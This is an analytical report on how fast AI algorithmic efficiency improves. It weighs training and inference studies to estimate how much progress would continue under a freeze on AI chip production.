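Scher measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the gain in the best capability reachable with a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because the ideal comparison would require training a model with old methods and a modern amount of compute.

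Developers who are catching up know that their goal is achievable, may know roughly how the leader reached it, and can often train on the leader's outputs. Developers trying to build the most capable model in the world have none of this help.

The clearest evidence for a gap comes from an MIT paper, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). It analyzed the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. From early 2023 to late 2024, methods shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold, or very roughly 3.5-fold per year. The smallest models improved much faster. The minimum compute for one modest score fell 50-fold over the period among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

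The best model at the end of the period was trained with almost 5,000 times as much compute as the best one at the start, and Mertens and colleagues find that this increase alone can account for the whole improvement in the top score. They expect frontier progress to slow considerably if compute stops growing so fast, which supports the case for a hardware-only pause. They also confirm Whitfill's suspicion that methods differ greatly between companies. Some developers of smaller models were up to 61 times as efficient as others.

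Frontier progress is probably slower than catch-up progress but well above zero, so the best models could keep improving even if hardware were frozen. The data behind these findings end only months after the first reasoning models appeared, and every model that set a capability record in the benchmark-stitching study after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Ho notes that capabilities kept rising in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

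Catch-up progress is the measure that matters for the worry that dangerous capabilities will spread. At threefold per year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 100 chips after a little over six years. At 10-fold it would take 100 chips after three years, and at 60-fold after about 20 months. A ban on new chips would do little to prevent this, since 100 chips are easy to find in the existing stock.

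Frontier progress matters for the separate worry that the leading companies will build more dangerous models than any that exist today. Multiplying a frozen chip stock's effective compute by 60 every year would confuse catch-up progress with frontier progress, and would probably exaggerate how fast the best models could advance. Ho's range of 2 to 50 is a safer guide, though it also relies heavily on catch-up data. A freeze could therefore usefully slow progress in the most capable models while older capabilities kept spreading to smaller groups.

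### Small models that learn from large ones

Distillation is one of the main reasons catching up takes little compute. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher." An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance and took about 3 percent of the compute. Published figures usually count only the student's training run. If a teacher took 10^26 FLOP and a student took 10^24 to reach nearly the same ability, the data would show a 100-fold gain in efficiency, although the student could not have existed without the larger run.

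Distillation contributes much less to frontier progress. If the largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation lets others reproduce that model's abilities with less compute, but it does not help a second run of 10^25 FLOP produce a more capable model than the first.

It is hard to say how much of the measured progress comes from distillation. In the benchmark-stitching study, Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, and including them lowered the central estimate only from sixfold to fivefold. That suggests a small effect, but companies often do not disclose which models they distilled, and many recent models learned from text that other models wrote. Even a leading model such as OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Scher deliberately included distilled models because developers will keep using existing models to train new ones.

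A chip freeze would affect distillation gradually. Existing models could still serve as teachers, so developers with few chips could keep closing the gap to today's best systems. To go further, they would need stronger teachers, which come mostly from the largest training runs, and a freeze would eventually hold those back. Past rates of catch-up are therefore a reasonable guide to the first year or two of a freeze but may be too high for later years. Companies can also restrict access to their best models, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI employees' use of Claude.

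### What the headline rates combine

Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that the usual figures lump together several kinds of improvement. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, excluding the transformer itself, probably total less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30 percent per year. Data-related gains, including those from distillation and text from paid experts, may be larger, but he gives no general figure for them. He also does not try to quantify the gains from methods that let models handle much longer texts, though he considers these methods very important.

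Engineers also tune software to particular chips, and Byrnes thinks this can produce large gains that soon reach a limit. If a training run uses a third of its chips' peak speed, perfect tuning could at most triple its output. Some of this work also gets counted twice. Suppose a company adds chips, its efficiency drops because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and its engineers then restore the old level. The company may call this algorithmic progress, but the result is the same efficiency on more chips, which the estimate of compute growth already includes. With no new chips to adapt to, engineers would have less of this work to do.

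As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, tuning 2.5 and better data 8. Excluding hardware leaves a 100-fold gain over seven years, or about 1.9-fold per year, which falls to about 1.4-fold per year if better data is also excluded. Byrnes has never trained a language model and presents the split only as plausible.

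The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, yields a similar estimate. Entrants try to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s, all using the same data. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach calculates from the records that efficiency improved about 1.6-fold per year between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.2-fold including better use of data. Some of the winning techniques work only at that model size, and entrants optimize for this one test, so the gains may not carry over to larger models.

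These low figures leave out changes that Byrnes does not think of as efficiency, such as training models to reason, use tools or work with images. These changes let models do things that earlier ones could not at any practical scale. Ho cites one estimate that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with roughly ten times the training compute. An advance of that size would equal about five years of progress at 1.6-fold per year, and a freeze on chip production would not prohibit the research behind it.

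## Experiments on which efficiency gains depend on scale

Whitfill recommends experiments to avoid the bias in historical data. If researchers choose each model's method and amount of compute, a company's other strengths cannot distort the result.

The usual experiment is an ablation. Researchers train a model, replace one component with an older version, retrain the model on the same text, and compare how much compute the two versions need to reach the same loss. Only that component has changed, so it must be the cause of any difference. If the older version needs twice as much compute, the newer component gives a twofold gain.

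Researchers can also repeat the comparison with larger models to see whether the gain changes with scale. Historical data are poorly suited to this. Ho and colleagues could not check for scale dependence in their benchmark-stitching study because too few of their models covered a wide range of compute. Scale dependence matters for a chip freeze because a gain that depends on ever larger training runs would stop growing once the runs stopped getting larger.

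### Most innovations add little

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on several well-known changes to language models for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), using a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The two largest efficiency gains were each a little under twofold. One came from moving normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, to an earlier point in each layer. The other came from AdamW, a training procedure that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. A newer way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain and a newer activation function gave a 1.17-fold gain, while changes to the learning-rate schedule changed efficiency by less than 5 percent.

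Swapping one component at a time also exaggerates how much each has improved. The researchers built a "retro" transformer with four older components at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.4 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare swapping a single component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it.

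They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language models before the transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, while a transformer processes all the tokens at once. At this small scale, the modern transformer was only 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, or 7.9 times in a later revision of the paper.

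Gundlach and colleagues used published estimates for three other changes: a threefold gain from better data, a 1.6-fold gain from better ways of splitting text into tokens, and a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their parts for each token. These bring the total to about 60-fold, far below the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 historical estimate.

### How a steeper curve makes the gain grow

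Larger models explain much of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at eight sizes each, up to 11 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3-fold at about 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, while the modern transformer's advantage over the retro one hardly changed with scale. The switch from LSTMs to transformers was thus a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its efficiency gain grows with compute.

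A small example shows why. Suppose that an old and a new method perform equally well at 10^15 FLOP, and that each reduces its avoidable error according to

error = (C / 10^15)^(−α)

where C is training compute. Let α be 0.075 for the old method and 0.1 for the new one. The old method then needs about 10,000 times as much compute to halve its error, and the new one only about 1,000 times as much.

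| Compute used by the new method | Avoidable error | Compute the old method needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 1 | 10^15 FLOP | 1× |
| 10^18 FLOP | 1/2 | 10^19 FLOP | 10× |
| 10^21 FLOP | 1/4 | 10^23 FLOP | 100× |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1/8 | 10^27 FLOP | 1,000× |

The gain equals (C / 10^15)^(0.1/0.075 − 1), which is the cube root of C / 10^15. If developers increase compute fivefold per year, the gain grows by 71 percent per year without any new invention, and it stops growing if compute does. The exponents in the example, 0.1 and 0.075, are close to those Gundlach and colleagues measured, 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs.

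Byrnes likewise argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that researchers doing a statistical study can mistake the growing benefit of one old invention for a stream of new ones. The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method they use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of transformers with the same mixture-of-experts design, each trained with more compute than the last. The series would appear to improve in efficiency by 63 percent per year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers, because they assume that mixture-of-experts gives a constant twofold gain over those.

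Scale dependence may also help explain why *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* found faster progress at higher levels of performance. Reaching those levels takes more compute, and methods that scale well give their largest gains when compute is high.

### Rebuilding the historical gain

To see whether scale could account for the 22,000-fold estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the largest training runs of 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 725-fold gain.

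A second scale-dependent change, in how developers divide compute between model size and training text, gives a 3.7-fold efficiency gain. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more training text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed in 2022 that the two should grow in equal proportion. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute in small training runs but much more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3.7-fold gain from known scaling laws rather than measuring it by training models.

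The remaining innovations, whose gains are treated as constant, contribute a further 2.6-fold gain. Multiplying the three figures gives a total gain of about 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.23-fold per year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 89 percent of this total, measured in doublings. The total is about a third of the 22,000-fold figure, and better data, better tokenizers or many small innovations could explain the gap.

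A later revision of the paper lowers the total to 3,360-fold, with 88 percent from scale-dependent changes. The total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold depending on the assumptions, but scale-dependent changes contribute most of the central estimate in both versions.

### Advances that work at any scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, ask whether language models would keep improving if compute stayed at its current level. They call an advance compute-independent if it gives similar gains at every scale, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears in large models. From published results, they estimate that the transformer gave a 20- to 50-fold gain and mixture-of-experts a 7- to 11-fold gain, and they class both as compute-dependent. Each of their compute-independent examples gave less than a twofold gain.

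The researchers also tested several advances on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each model for 50,000 steps and measured the gain as the number of steps the baseline needed to reach a given loss divided by the number the modified model needed.

| Advance | Class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
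| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

FlashAttention speeds up training by moving data around the chip more efficiently, without reducing the number of operations. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes. Multi-query attention and sparse attention simplify the step in which a transformer relates each token to earlier ones. Both made the smaller model worse, which is consistent with their being compute-dependent advances.

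The results fit the two classes only loosely. The combined gain from the compute-independent advances fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so these gains may be much smaller in frontier models. The compute-dependent advances came close to a gain of 1, the break-even point, but never exceeded it. The figures for the larger model are also inconsistent, because both compute-dependent methods reached a lower loss than the baseline, which should mean a gain above 1 under the paper's definition. Sparse attention in particular may already have been helping.

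Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware controls "are no silver bullet" because models could still improve through compute-independent advances, but that controls would slow the most valuable advances. As further evidence, they cite DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million GPU hours to train, while Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million and performs similarly or worse. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment because the models also differed in data, chips and many design choices.

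One useful advance that works at any scale is enough to conclude that some progress would continue under a freeze, and there are several. The experiments don't show how fast it would continue, because they measured techniques that developers already use and would gain nothing by adopting again. The speed would depend on how often researchers found new techniques.

### Gains that are larger or smaller than they look

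Other studies suggest that small tests can understate or overstate gains at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues' twofold figure for mixture-of-experts may be too low for large models. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) finds that the gain grows with compute and predicts more than sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP for a model that uses about 3 percent of its experts at a time. However, a theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), derives the same scaling exponents as for ordinary transformers when compute is measured by the parameters in use. It finds that under some conditions adding experts mainly gives a fixed advantage.

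Other gains shrink as models get larger. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Earlier papers had reported that new optimizers made training 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, but they overstated the gains because their baselines were poorly tuned. With all ten carefully tuned, the best group was 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. A commenter on Byrnes's post credited Muon, one of the ten, with about a twofold gain, which now looks optimistic for large models.

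Better data may matter more than any of these changes. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of training text from the same years. The models used up to 10^19 FLOP, and the researchers scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better text gave a 12-fold gain and better designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. Using both gave about a 15-fold gain (1.57-fold per year), much less than the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two.

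Unlike the historical studies, this experiment separates data from design. But the gains from data may also shrink with scale. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits greatly from carefully filtered text, while a large one can learn from a bigger and messier collection. Most of the collections were also drawn from the same archive of web pages, and filtering can improve a fixed archive only so much.

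### How far the curves can be stretched

The main weakness of Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction is that it extrapolates far beyond its experiments. Their transformers used at most about 10^18 FLOP and their LSTMs less than 10^17, but the reconstruction extends the curves to 10^23. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calls this "heroically extrapolating" and notes that scale dependence might itself change with scale. Ho still mostly accepts the argument, though he estimates a 10-fold gain per year, far above their 2.23-fold.

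Extrapolating this far makes the estimate sensitive to small errors in the exponents. With the measured exponents, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow another 213-fold between 10^17 and 10^23 FLOP. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.072 instead of 0.067, the advantage would grow only 56-fold.

An error of that size is plausible, because researchers have spent years tuning transformers but few have studied how LSTMs scale. Gundlach and colleagues tuned both designs equally but used a simple LSTM with one layer, and they accept that better settings might narrow the gap. They acknowledge that most earlier studies found that model design had little effect on the exponents. However, a 2021 study of speech models found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs, and the transformer exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured is close to that of another group using similar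 data. The direction of their result is therefore more certain than its size.

The experiments also leave out much of what has improved AI since 2023. A co-author of the paper, replying to Byrnes's post, said that reinforcement learning and methods for handling long texts are important but fall outside the period the paper covers. Reinforcement learning, which produced the reasoning models, trains a model by rewarding successful answers. Its benefits may depend strongly on scale, since a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Ho suggests that it would have been a waste of time on GPT-2. But nobody has measured how its efficiency gain changes with compute. A model that is already large enough could also keep improving through better training tasks, without a larger training run.

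These omissions help explain an apparent conflict with the historical data. Gundlach and colleagues infer that new algorithms have helped large developers much more than small ones, while Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for modest benchmark scores fell fastest among the smallest models. Gundlach and colleagues studied model designs and how well they predict text, whereas the result from Mertens and colleagues also reflects gains from better data and distillation from larger models. Slow progress in algorithms for small models would therefore not prevent existing capabilities from spreading.

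### What frozen compute would leave

Scale dependence strengthens the case for a hardware-only pause. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates from Gundlach and colleagues' original figures that efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but would have improved only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, which developers have already made. Innovations whose gains don't depend on scale improved efficiency 2.6-fold in total, equivalent to about 13 percent per year over those eight years.

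Suppose that effective compute normally grows 15-fold per year, as in the earlier case, but that methods and data improve only 1.57-fold per year when compute is fixed. By a rough calculation, a freeze would then leave log 1.57 / log 15, or about 17 percent, of the usual doublings, compared with 41 percent if methods and data improved threefold per year. Progress that would have taken two years would take 12. This estimate is pessimistic for AI developers because the 1.57-fold rate comes from small models and leaves out reinforcement learning, text written by experts and text generated by other models.

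Progress could be faster if training runs kept growing for a while on existing chips, or if someone invented a new scale-dependent method. A freeze stops old methods from becoming more valuable, but a new one would still deliver its full gain at whatever scale developers had already reached. In the example above, a developer stuck at 10^24 FLOP would gain 1,000-fold at once by switching from the old method to the new one. A chip shortage might make such a method harder to find, because its benefits might not show up in small tests.

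Forethought therefore thinks scale dependence could raise or lower forecasts of progress at constant compute. If past gains came mostly from growing compute, progress should slow when the growth stops. But each increase in scale may make new kinds of improvement possible, so gains found with much smaller runs are a poor guide to how many improvements remain.

If most efficiency gains depend on scale, a cap on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than one would expect from a constant threefold rate, and governments would have less need to restrict research. A hardware-only pause is looser than such a cap, so it would have the full benefit only once the largest runs stopped growing.

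Restricting research while compute keeps growing could fail for the same reason. Forethought criticizes AI 2040, a proposal that would slow algorithmic progress while letting training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. As runs grow, scale-dependent methods become easier to notice. If nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a poorly implemented transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM at current scales, and someone would probably find it. Limits on research would be more likely to work if compute also stopped growing.

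## Price data on the cost of running models

Better methods also cut the compute needed to run a finished model. Suppose a fixed set of chips can run one million copies of a model, and the compute needed for the same work falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, the same chips could run 27 million copies, one million copies that each reason 27 times as long, or nine million that each reason three times as long.

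Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the AI hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) using today's most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. A production halt would prevent much of that hardware from being built, but owners of existing chips could still run many more agents by switching to cheaper models.

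Cheaper inference also helps developers build better models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each task, so much of the computation goes into generating answers. Developers also use models to generate training text for other models, and researchers have to run each experimental model to test whether a new method works.

### From prices to algorithms

Companies rarely publish how much compute their models use per answer, so researchers estimate it from prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) uses archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It multiplies these by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark to get the cost of the whole test. Prices per token alone can mislead, because a reasoning model may be cheap per token but write very long answers.

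The researchers then fitted

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where t is time and the logit function stretches out scores near 0 and 100 percent. The coefficient β₂ shows how fast the cost of a fixed score changes. They used only models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score. For these, the cost fell 5.3-fold per year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold on AIME, a mathematics competition. It fell 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, but that result comes from 13 data points and its 90 percent interval includes no fall at all.

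Prices can fall because competition reduces profit margins. To limit this effect, the researchers looked separately at open models, whose prices should stay close to costs because any company can host them. They then adjusted for cheaper hardware, using an estimate that the cost of a given level of chip performance falls 30 percent per year.

| Yearly fall in the cost of a fixed score | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
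|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open models only | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Open models, without hardware gains | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| 90 percent interval for the last figure | 1.5× to 6.8× | 1.4× to 7.9× |

The remainder is about threefold per year, close to the usual estimate for training. The GPQA figure is also the main input to Tadepalli's pooled 2.5-fold estimate.

The threefold rate applies only to the most cost-efficient models. Across all open models, the GPQA data show no clear efficiency gain after adjusting for hardware. Gundlach and colleagues suspect this is because many developers prioritize other things, such as speed.

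The hardware correction may also be too small. Li finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running a model depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that inference performance can improve much more than raw computing speed. If the correction missed a gain as large as the gap between Li's two growth figures, the GPQA figure would drop from 3.2-fold to about 1.8-fold per year. This is a rough estimate because Li's figures measure total capacity rather than price.

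An earlier estimate by the same MIT team, from October 2025, was three- to tenfold. In *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues compared old and new models at mid-2025 prices, when every host could use current hardware. The lowest price for an open model of a given quality fell about 12-fold per year, while a regression on a wider set of models gave a three- to fourfold annual decline. Input tokens, which the model reads, were getting cheaper almost twice as fast as output tokens, which it writes. Reinforcement learning and generating training text rely mostly on output tokens, so they may benefit less than the overall rate suggests.

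### Two very different estimates from 2026

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 percent per quarter, or 13-fold per year. Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that this is six times as fast as the fall in the price of computing. In early 2025, scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond with a model in OpenAI's o3 series cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question, according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok 2026). That is a fall of more than 80-fold per year, far faster than the 13-fold average, which also reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit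 margins.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores and found a much slower fall. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40 percent per year (95 percent interval 10 to 59 percent), but it did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price per completed task, but had data on only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, too few to test Roodman's result.

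Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measures. Zhu's main index covers the whole market, including expensive models that few cost-conscious buyers would choose, while Roodman tracks the cheapest option. Roodman's approach is closer to what would happen under a freeze, since chip owners facing a shortage would have good reason to run the most efficient model available. The choice of models doesn't explain the whole gap, however, because in Zhu's data the price per token of even the cheapest models above a fixed level of capability fell by only 37 to 57 percent per year.

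Following the cheapest option also makes an estimate more vulnerable to models that do better on tests than elsewhere. Zhu could check nine benchmarks for this problem, and six showed a pattern consistent with test questions leaking into training data. Excluding those six lowers the estimated fall from 40 to 29 percent per year, and the interval then includes zero. Saturated benchmarks, on which most models get nearly every question right, also can't distinguish a cheap model that matches an expensive one from a cheap model that is slightly worse.

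List prices also leave out bulk discounts, and a company may sell below cost to win customers. They can miss real savings too. A given model's list price fell by only about 7 percent per year after release, so the company may keep most of the savings if engineers find a cheaper way to run it. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030*, a 2026 scenario analysis, objects that the steepest price falls combine the effects of hardware, smaller models, thinner margins and sending easy questions to cheap models. Its projections use an efficiency trend of only 30 to 45 percent per year.

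A chip freeze would make prices an even worse guide to efficiency. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens already appears to be growing much faster than supply. If chip production stopped, scarcity could push prices up while the compute needed per answer kept falling. A government that watched prices might conclude that progress had stopped, so it would need data on how much compute models use.

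### Where the savings come from

The MIT team's October 2025 article divides the savings into two kinds. Developers can reduce the number of active parameters, which are the ones a model uses for each token, or lower the cost of running each parameter. The number of active parameters determines how much arithmetic a chip performs and how much data it fetches from memory.

Smaller models now often match older large ones. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, which had been OpenAI's flagship 11 weeks earlier. Luna costs a fifth as much per token and did better on nine of 23 benchmarks and worse on the other 14. The cheapest models are still somewhat worse at recalling details from long texts and answering the hardest academic questions. OpenAI does not publish the models' sizes, so the price is only an indirect sign that Luna is smaller.

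Such savings often require more training. Developers may distill a larger model into a small one, or train a small one on far more text than would be efficient for its size. Both approaches use extra compute once, during training, to reduce the compute needed each time the model runs.

Sparse models, such as mixture-of-experts designs, use only some of their parameters for each token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) cites a DeepSeek model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion, an 18-fold reduction in compute. The reduction at equal quality is smaller, because a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, would not need 671 billion to perform as well. In the data for *The Price of Progress*, sparse models were usually the best value among mid-priced and expensive open models, but dense ones were cheaper at the lowest scores.

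Storing each parameter less precisely saves memory. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) lists the move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers among six causes of falling prices. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in 2025, stores most of its 117 billion parameters at about 4 bits each and fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At 16 bits, the parameters would take up 234 gigabytes and need at least three such chips.

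Better serving software lowers the cost of running a model without changing its weights. One important technique, caching, saves the results of processing earlier text so that the chip need not repeat the work. An agent that writes code reads the same files and instructions again at every step. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports a benchmark of such work in which more than 95 percent of the input came from the cache. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) lists September 2026 prices for Anthropic's Sonnet 5 of $2 per million input tokens, $0.20 for cached ones and $2.50 for adding new ones to the cache. With 95 percent of the input cached and the rest added to the cache, the average is about $0.32 per million input tokens, roughly a sixth of the ordinary price.

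Newer models can also solve the same problems while generating less text. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that each solved about 27 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. The cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive.

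### What longer reasoning buys

Owners of a fixed fleet could use these savings to let each model reason for longer. In OpenAI's tests of o1, its first reasoning model, about 100 times as much inference raised the AIME score from around 20 percent to around 80 percent, or about 30 percentage points for every tenfold increase. If efficiency improved threefold per year, a fixed fleet would need a little over four years to give every copy 100 times as much reasoning.

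The regressions in *The Price of Progress* relate benchmark scores to cost across many models. Among the most cost-efficient ones, a tenfold increase in cost was associated with a rise from 50 to about 64 percent on GPQA Diamond and from 50 to about 82 percent on AIME. At that rate, the 27-fold increase in the opening example would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent on GPQA Diamond and about 90 percent on AIME. These figures probably overstate the benefit of longer reasoning, because the more expensive models were often larger as well.

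Longer reasoning has diminishing returns because each further gain requires multiplying compute again. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. A model also cannot solve some tasks however long it reasons. Epoch AI points out that more reinforcement learning can bring such tasks within reach, partly by teaching the model to use longer answers well. The best models' scores on Epoch's capability index have risen by 14 points per year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models that do not reason. That gain came from new training as well as longer answers, so a developer could not have obtained it just by giving an older model more time.

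Recent progress has also depended on rising spending. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the best models on these benchmarks grew between threefold and 18-fold per year. When they held the cost of a test constant, GPQA scores improved only about half as fast and AIME scores about 85 percent as fast. The difference may arise because reinforcement learning can improve mathematics scores without requiring longer answers. A fixed fleet of chips could not keep multiplying the compute it uses, so a freeze would probably slow progress more in some subjects than in others. The slowdown would be somewhat larger than these figures imply, because the same budget still bought better hardware each year.

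### Which gains would reach an inference-only chip

The inference-only chips in Krueger's hardwired pause would block some of these gains, mostly those that require new weights.

| Gain | Chip limited to approved models | Chip with one model etched into it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning or more attempts | Available | Available |
| Caching and better scheduling | Available if owners can update the software | Limited by the chip's design |
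| Lower-precision weights | Needs approval of the new version | Needs a new chip |
| Smaller, sparser or more concise models | Needs approval | Needs a new chip |

Some cases, such as speculative decoding, would be harder to classify. In this technique, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all at once, which speeds up the answer without changing the main model's weights. The small model would presumably need approval too.

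The MIT team found that the cost per parameter had fallen relatively little for high-quality models, which suggests that most of the savings on these models came from using fewer active parameters. If regulators stopped approving new models, they might block the larger share of these gains, and a fleet of inference-only chips would improve much more slowly than threefold per year.

Regulators would probably keep approving some models, however, and a more efficient model could increase the total amount of AI work even if it were no more capable than an approved one. If it needed a third of the compute, the same chips could run three times as many copies. Rules that considered only what a single copy can do would still allow it. An approval rule meant to limit the total amount of AI work would also have to consider how much compute a model needs to run.

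Longer reasoning would be hard to control even if the list of approved models never changed. Someone who normally runs one million copies of a model could instead run 10,000 and give each 100 times as much compute. Regulators would therefore need to test models with far more reasoning time than ordinary users pay for, and repeat the tests as people found better ways to combine many attempts.

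## Whether algorithm research slows when chip supply stops

Methods may improve more slowly during a chip freeze, because researchers need chips to test new ones. Most of the calculations so far have assumed that improvement would continue at its usual pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs, along with similar ratios for Chinese companies. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* warns that even a slowdown in compute growth could make it harder to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

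### What past innovations needed

Peter Barnett of MIRI checked this idea against past research in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). The paper lists 36 innovations used in pretraining two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each innovation, Barnett read the original paper, added up the compute for its experiments, and recorded how powerful the hardware was. Some of the results appear below, with hardware converted to H100s at about 1,000 trillion operations per second each.

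| Innovation | Purpose | Compute for experiments | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 FLOP | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Basic model design | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 0.09 |
| AdamW | Adjusts weights during training | 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP | 0.3 |
| FlashAttention | Moves data around the chip efficiently | 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 2.5 |
| ZeRO | Spreads a model's training across many chips | Negligible | 50 |

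A method can take little compute to discover even if it needs a great deal to reach its full value. Most of the transformer's advantage over older designs, for example, appears only in large models, but its inventors ran each of their published experiments on a single machine with eight chips. Eight H100s at a third of their peak speed could repeat all of those experiments in about four hours.

Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no training compute. They do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. Some still need many chips for a short time, as ZeRO did.

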